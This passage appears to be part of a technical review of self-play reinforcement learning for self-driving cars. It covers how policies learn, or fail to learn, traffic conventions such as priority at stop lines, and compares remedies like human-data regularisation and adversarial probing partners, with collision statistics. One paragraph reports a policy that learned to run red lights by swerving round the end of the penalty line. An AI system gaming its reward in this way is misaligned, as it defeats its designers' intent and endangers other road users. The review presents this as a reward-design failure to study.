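Suppose that people at the narrow gap let the northbound car go first in a fraction q of encounters and the southbound car in the rest. With the usual team reward, a policy that follows the northbound rule earns 1 whenever the person follows it too. In a mismatch, both cars go half of the time and both wait half of the time, for an average of −5. The two possible rules therefore earn

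$$\text{northbound first: } 6q-5,\qquad \text{southbound first: } 1-6q.$$

At q = 0.95 these values are 0.7 and −4.7, although each policy earns the full 1 among its own copies. A policy that always yields earns 0.5 among people, whichever rule they follow, and 0 among its own copies. Following the northbound rule beats always yielding only if q is above 11/12, so a designer who is less sure than that about local habits does better with a car that always yields.

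### New partners and new scenes

The problem of driving with unfamiliar partners differs from non-stationarity because it remains after training, when neither the policy nor its partners are changing. More self-play would not help, because the policy already works well with copies of itself. The problem also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a policy does badly in scenes it did not train on.

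Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, ran tests that separate the two effects. They trained a shared policy with PPO in 200 recorded traffic scenes in the Nocturne simulator, then changed the scenes, the partners or both. In the tests with human partners, the policy drove one vehicle and the others repeated their recorded paths. The table shows how many of the controlled vehicles collided:

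| | Among copies | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 training scenes | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| 10,000 new scenes | 8.9% | 27.3% |

New scenes add 5 percentage points when the policy drives with copies of itself, while new partners add 20 percentage points in scenes it was trained on. Between 40 and 65 per cent of the vehicles whose path crossed at least one other vehicle's path collided with the replayed drivers.

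Some of this increase comes from unusual timing rather than from clashing conventions about who goes first. A replayed driver cannot brake, so a car that reaches a junction two seconds earlier than the original driver did may be hit by someone who would have slowed down in reality.

### Who gives way in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia examined which traffic rules self-play produces. They want to put a policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and places 32 agents, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres wide. A tenth of the agents start parked. The program adds up to 48 more stationary vehicles and pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths.

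The rewards follow Gigaflow's, with random weights for each agent, but include nothing about giving way at a stop line. The map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and most signs in Tartu are yield signs, so the researchers did not want cars to halt at empty junctions. They trained two small networks for eight to ten days each on one GPU. The tests of traffic rules used the Transformer-based network, which has no memory and collected 57 years of simulated driving.

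In the main test, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. The same policy drove both cars. There were no collisions in 63 such conflicts, but the car at the stop line gave way in only 41 per cent of them, and the car on the main road gave way in the other 59 per cent. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of one conflict, in which the car on the side road now gave way.

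These percentages correspond to 37 and 26 conflicts, a split that could easily arise by chance if both cars were equally likely to go first. Yet the two cars nearly always agree on which goes first, so they must be using other cues, perhaps small differences in speed or position. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first in all 63 conflicts. The test does not show whether the policy would detect in time that such a driver was not slowing down.

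When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove across in front of them in 15 per cent, and passed behind them in 71 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a total yielding rate of 85 per cent for walking pedestrians. But passing behind people is safe only if they keep walking, as the pedestrians in training do because they follow fixed paths. A real pedestrian who notices a car close by may stop or step back.

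The policies also drove among scripted cars in CARLA, where they got stuck in 17 per cent of scenarios. In one typical case, the policy pulls out to pass a vehicle and meets an oncoming scripted car. Both brake in time, but then neither moves out of the way. Sisask and colleagues say their policies scored low in CARLA partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, although these policies, unlike Gigaflow's, had never trained on CARLA's maps.

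The policy also learned to run red lights by swerving into the oncoming lane. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction and penalises a car for crossing it, so a car could avoid the penalty by going round the end of the line. This manoeuvre accounted for 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in CARLA. The other 84 per cent arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

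### Failures of convention and failures of reward

Going round a red line is a failure of reward design. It would be dangerous even if every other car ran a copy of the same policy, and it calls for a better rule, such as a penalty for being inside the junction on red. Giving way while on the main road is a failure of convention. It does no harm among copies, and the reward is the same whichever car goes first. The standoffs are mostly failures of convention too, since a partner that backed off would have resolved them.

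A policy trained by self-play does learn a traffic rule when breaking it lowers the policy's reward among copies of itself. In 127 of 128 scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning. This rule probably emerged, while priority at stop lines did not, because turning across a neighbour's path risks a crash whoever is driving the other car. The policy had the stop lines in its input, but nothing in training rewarded using them.

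A designer can build a convention into the reward function, for example by penalising cars that fail to yield. This requires a program that can recognise yielding, and Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to do this at stop lines. They suggest using human driving data for such cases.

### A small penalty for unusual driving

Very little data may be enough to choose between two conventions. On their grid, Lerer and Peysakhovich gave the agents 20 recorded decisions, two for each agent, from the group they would later join, and added a training term that raised the probability of those decisions. The agents then drove on the same side as that group, although 20 decisions were far too few to learn driving by imitation alone. Self-play taught the agents to drive, and the recordings were needed only to select one of two solutions.

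Human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), which Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced, brings this idea to recorded traffic. First, a network τ learns to imitate human drivers from 30 minutes of data. It then stays fixed while a shared policy π trains in self-play to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two networks give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more. Suppose the imitation network pulls out in front of a main-road car 10 per cent of the time. The divergence is about 1.76 for a policy that pulls out 90 per cent of the time and 0.04 for one that does so 20 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.06 the penalty is small, but it is enough to decide between two conventions that earn the same reward. If imitation would take the car off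 the road, the reward can outweigh the penalty.

In the training scenes, HR-PPO had a collision rate of 10.1 per cent among replayed drivers, compared with 24.2 per cent for plain PPO. When each policy drove among copies of itself, the rates were 3.0 and 4.0 per cent respectively. HR-PPO also stayed much closer to the recorded paths, though the share of vehicles that reached their goals was about 1 percentage point lower.

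In new scenes the benefit was still large, with a collision rate of 14.7 per cent instead of 27.3. The imitation network alone collided about as often (14.4 per cent), but only 44 per cent of its vehicles reached their goals, compared with 76 per cent for HR-PPO. The recorded data is imperfect, and replaying its actions takes more than 12 per cent of vehicles off the road. HR-PPO avoided most of these errors, but a stronger penalty increased its off-road rate. In a sample of failures that Cornelisse and Vinitsky examined, about 35 per cent came from not anticipating what the recorded drivers would do.

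### A reference model that observes the whole scene

SPACeR replaces the small imitation network with a large traffic model trained on human data. In Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, this reference model receives the whole scene and gives a probability for each vehicle's next short movement. The shared policy still receives only local observations. Each car's reward becomes

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

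and training also penalises the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, with the two networks in the opposite order from HR-PPO.

The order matters when people sometimes do one thing and sometimes another. If they pull over early half of the time and late half of the time, HR-PPO's penalty grows without limit as the policy abandons one option, while SPACeR's never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. SPACeR's penalty therefore stays small for a car that always picks one of the human habits, but is large for behaviour that people almost never show.

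Chang and colleagues point out that the reference also helps with credit assignment, because it evaluates each car's action separately at every step. Like any teacher with extra information, though, the reference can act on things the car cannot observe. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the car, the car cannot learn when to copy it.

The main test was the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, whose realism score has a maximum of 1. The distance in the table is the average gap between a vehicle's simulated and recorded paths, measured in the closest of its simulated attempts.

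| Method | Realism | Distance from recorded path | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 212 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 212 |
| CAT-K, the reference model | 0.766 | 1.5 m | 22.5 |

SPACeR closes more than half of the realism gap between plain PPO and the reference, using a network one fiftieth of the reference's size. The reference does not have to be especially good. When it was a small model that scored 0.636, the trained policy still reached 0.732. Most of the benefit came from the KL penalty, and little from the added reward.

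The realism score is a doubtful measure of how well a car would coordinate with unfamiliar drivers. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park while the SPACeR car continued straight along the road. The SPACeR car received a low score for map use, although nothing was wrong with its driving. The score can also favour policies that reproduce errors in the recordings. Training SPACeR takes 24 to 48 hours on one GPU, not counting the training of the reference model on human data.

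### From ten minutes to thirty hours of data

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data such a penalty needs. They returned to HR-PPO's small imitation network but used a much faster simulator. It ran 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a consumer GPU, compared with 140 million steps in five days in the earlier study. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

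The next table includes only collisions in which the tested car drove into something ahead of it. The hard scenes are the 200 in which the car's recorded path crossed the most other paths. In the last column, IDM cars, which can brake, replace the recordings.

| Human driving used | 10,000 scenes, replayed drivers | Hard scenes, replayed drivers | Hard scenes, IDM cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
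| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut the at-fault collision rate in the ordinary scenes by two thirds, and sixty times as much data brought no further improvement there. A strong imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6 per cent. The realism score also rose from 0.680 without human data to 0.725 with 30 minutes, and then stayed level. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the imitation network limits further improvement.

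Among cars that can react (last column), however, three hours of human data gave almost the same rate as none, and the rates show no steady trend given sampling errors of about 0.4 points. The number of traffic scenes used for self-play mattered far more than the amount of human data. With 30 minutes of human driving, increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut the at-fault rate among replayed drivers in the hard scenes from 34.6 to 2.6 per cent. With the same 30 minutes of data, the penalty also raised the off-road rate among replayed drivers from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

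Part of the improvement may come more from slower driving than from conventions. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so the policy without human data reached its goal in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the regularised policy. The human data therefore also corrected a flaw in the reward. Slower driving would explain why the remaining crashes were milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent.

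Policies trained alone among replayed drivers had at-fault rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in the replay test, lower than for any policy in the table. They did worse among copies of themselves, as one would expect of policies that had adapted to drivers who never respond.

### Partners that look for weaknesses

UncArms tries to make a policy robust without any human driving. In Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, half of the agents in each episode drive normally and the other half also earn a reward for making their neighbours uncertain. To measure an agent's uncertainty, the program runs its network five times with different parts randomly switched off, and checks how much the predicted values and actions disagree. A probing agent i then receives

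$$\frac13\sum_{j}\big(U_j(t)-U_j(t-1)\big),$$

where j runs over its three nearest neighbours and $U_j$ is the uncertainty of neighbour j.

The reward depends on the change in a neighbour's uncertainty, so an agent gains nothing by driving up to a neighbour that is already uncertain. One network controls both probing and normal cars, and an extra input specifies each car's role. No car probes during the first half of training, so the cars can learn to drive. In the tests, every car has the normal role and the uncertainty measurement is switched off, so the finished policy needs no extra computation.

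| Test | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, UncArms | Collisions, ordinary self-play | Collisions, UncArms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, among copies | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan, replayed drivers | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2, replayed drivers | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The score is meant to be the share of cars that reach their goal without a collision. But on nuPlan the score and the collision rate add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot both be simple shares of the same set of drives. The collision rates are easier to interpret, and they hardly differ between the methods in the two tests with unfamiliar partners. On Waymo, UncArms has the higher collision rate, which Marvi and colleagues attribute to its more active attempts to reach the goal.

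Probing itself seems to help. Random switching-off without probing lowered the Waymo score to 98.50 per cent, and probing without the role input gave 99.18. But all the partners come from one network, and none of them models how people drive. Marvi and colleagues acknowledge that the policy will not necessarily respect right of way, because the reward does not include it. Probing can expose a car to more kinds of conflict, but it provides no information about which car people expect to go first.

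### Human data or varied partners

Researchers disagree about whether self-play needs human data. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that training against varied partners makes a policy more robust without solving the problem of incompatible conventions. The narrow-gap example supports their argument. If half of the training partners follow one rule and half follow the other, and the car cannot tell them apart, the best policy is to yield every time. This is safe, but if every car in a city did the same, they would block the streets. A car with memory might do better by watching how the other driver approaches, if the approach reveals the rule in time.

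On the other side are teams that rely on variety in the traffic, such as TerraZero's scripted road users. Wu and colleagues object that HR-PPO "tethers behavior to the logged demonstration distribution" and so keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. The follow-up system, from Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without demonstrations. Each type has its own way of moving and its own rewards, and every agent has random characteristics that the others cannot observe. (Wei-Jer Chang is the first author of both SPACeR and SHRED, so the two sides are not separate camps.)

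Chang and colleagues report that SHRED's simulated traffic is more realistic than that of earlier self-play methods anchored to human data. SHRED scored 0.631 on the 2023 version of the Waymo challenge, against 0.619 for Gigaflow. Its score fell to 0.604 when every type of road user had the same rewards, dynamics and policy components, which is good evidence that varying these by type helps.

SHRED still contains a good deal of human knowledge. Its designers reward pedestrians for using pavements and crossings and for waiting, let cyclists keep to the edge of the lane, and double a car's collision penalty if it hits a pedestrian. Cornelisse and colleagues want to replace this kind of hand-written reward with half an hour of recordings. The maps also supply conventions, such as the lane directions that TerraZero's policy followed in Singapore.

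Anchored policies need not inherit every fault of their data. The imitation network that Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 30 minutes of driving completed only 37 per cent of the replay scenes, while the self-play policy anchored to it completed about 97 per cent. However, the penalty applies in every situation that the policy reaches, including roadworks or accidents that may never occur in a short recording. In those situations, the penalty pulls the car towards the imitation network's unreliable predictions.

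### Tests that could separate them

The question remains open because the studies on each side use different simulators, rewards and amounts of training, and none of the four remedies has been tested with human drivers who could react. Cornelisse and Vinitsky propose pairing policies from separate training runs, as Killing and colleagues did in their narrow lane. If anchoring policies to human data leads them to the same convention, two anchored policies should cooperate about as well with each other as with their own copies, while two unanchored ones might not. Good cooperation between anchored policies would not prove that either drives well with people, since both could have learned the same mistake.

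The Tartu conflicts would allow a more direct test. One car would always follow the local priority rules, and the other would run either an anchored policy or one trained among varied partners. Researchers could count how often each car gives way, then repeat the test with the stop lines hidden. The 2026 policy of Cornelisse and colleagues would first need new inputs, because its description of the road includes lanes, painted lines and edges but no stop lines or traffic lights.

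Two controls would show what the human data contribute. The first would train a policy by self-play without human data, but with a reward for driving at human speeds. If collisions with replayed drivers then fell as far as they do with an anchor, the main effect of the data would have been to slow the cars down. The second would train one version of the policy with recordings from each of two places with different priority rules, then test both versions in both places. Each version would do better in the place its recordings came from if it had learned a local convention, but about equally well in both if it had only learned to drive more calmly.

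Both kinds of policy should also face rare situations that the recordings leave out, to test the opposite worry, about the limits of the data. For the remaining test, which replays cannot replace, Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest letting people drive alongside the policies in virtual reality, where a person can hesitate, insist on going first or change their mind without a misunderstanding injuring anyone.
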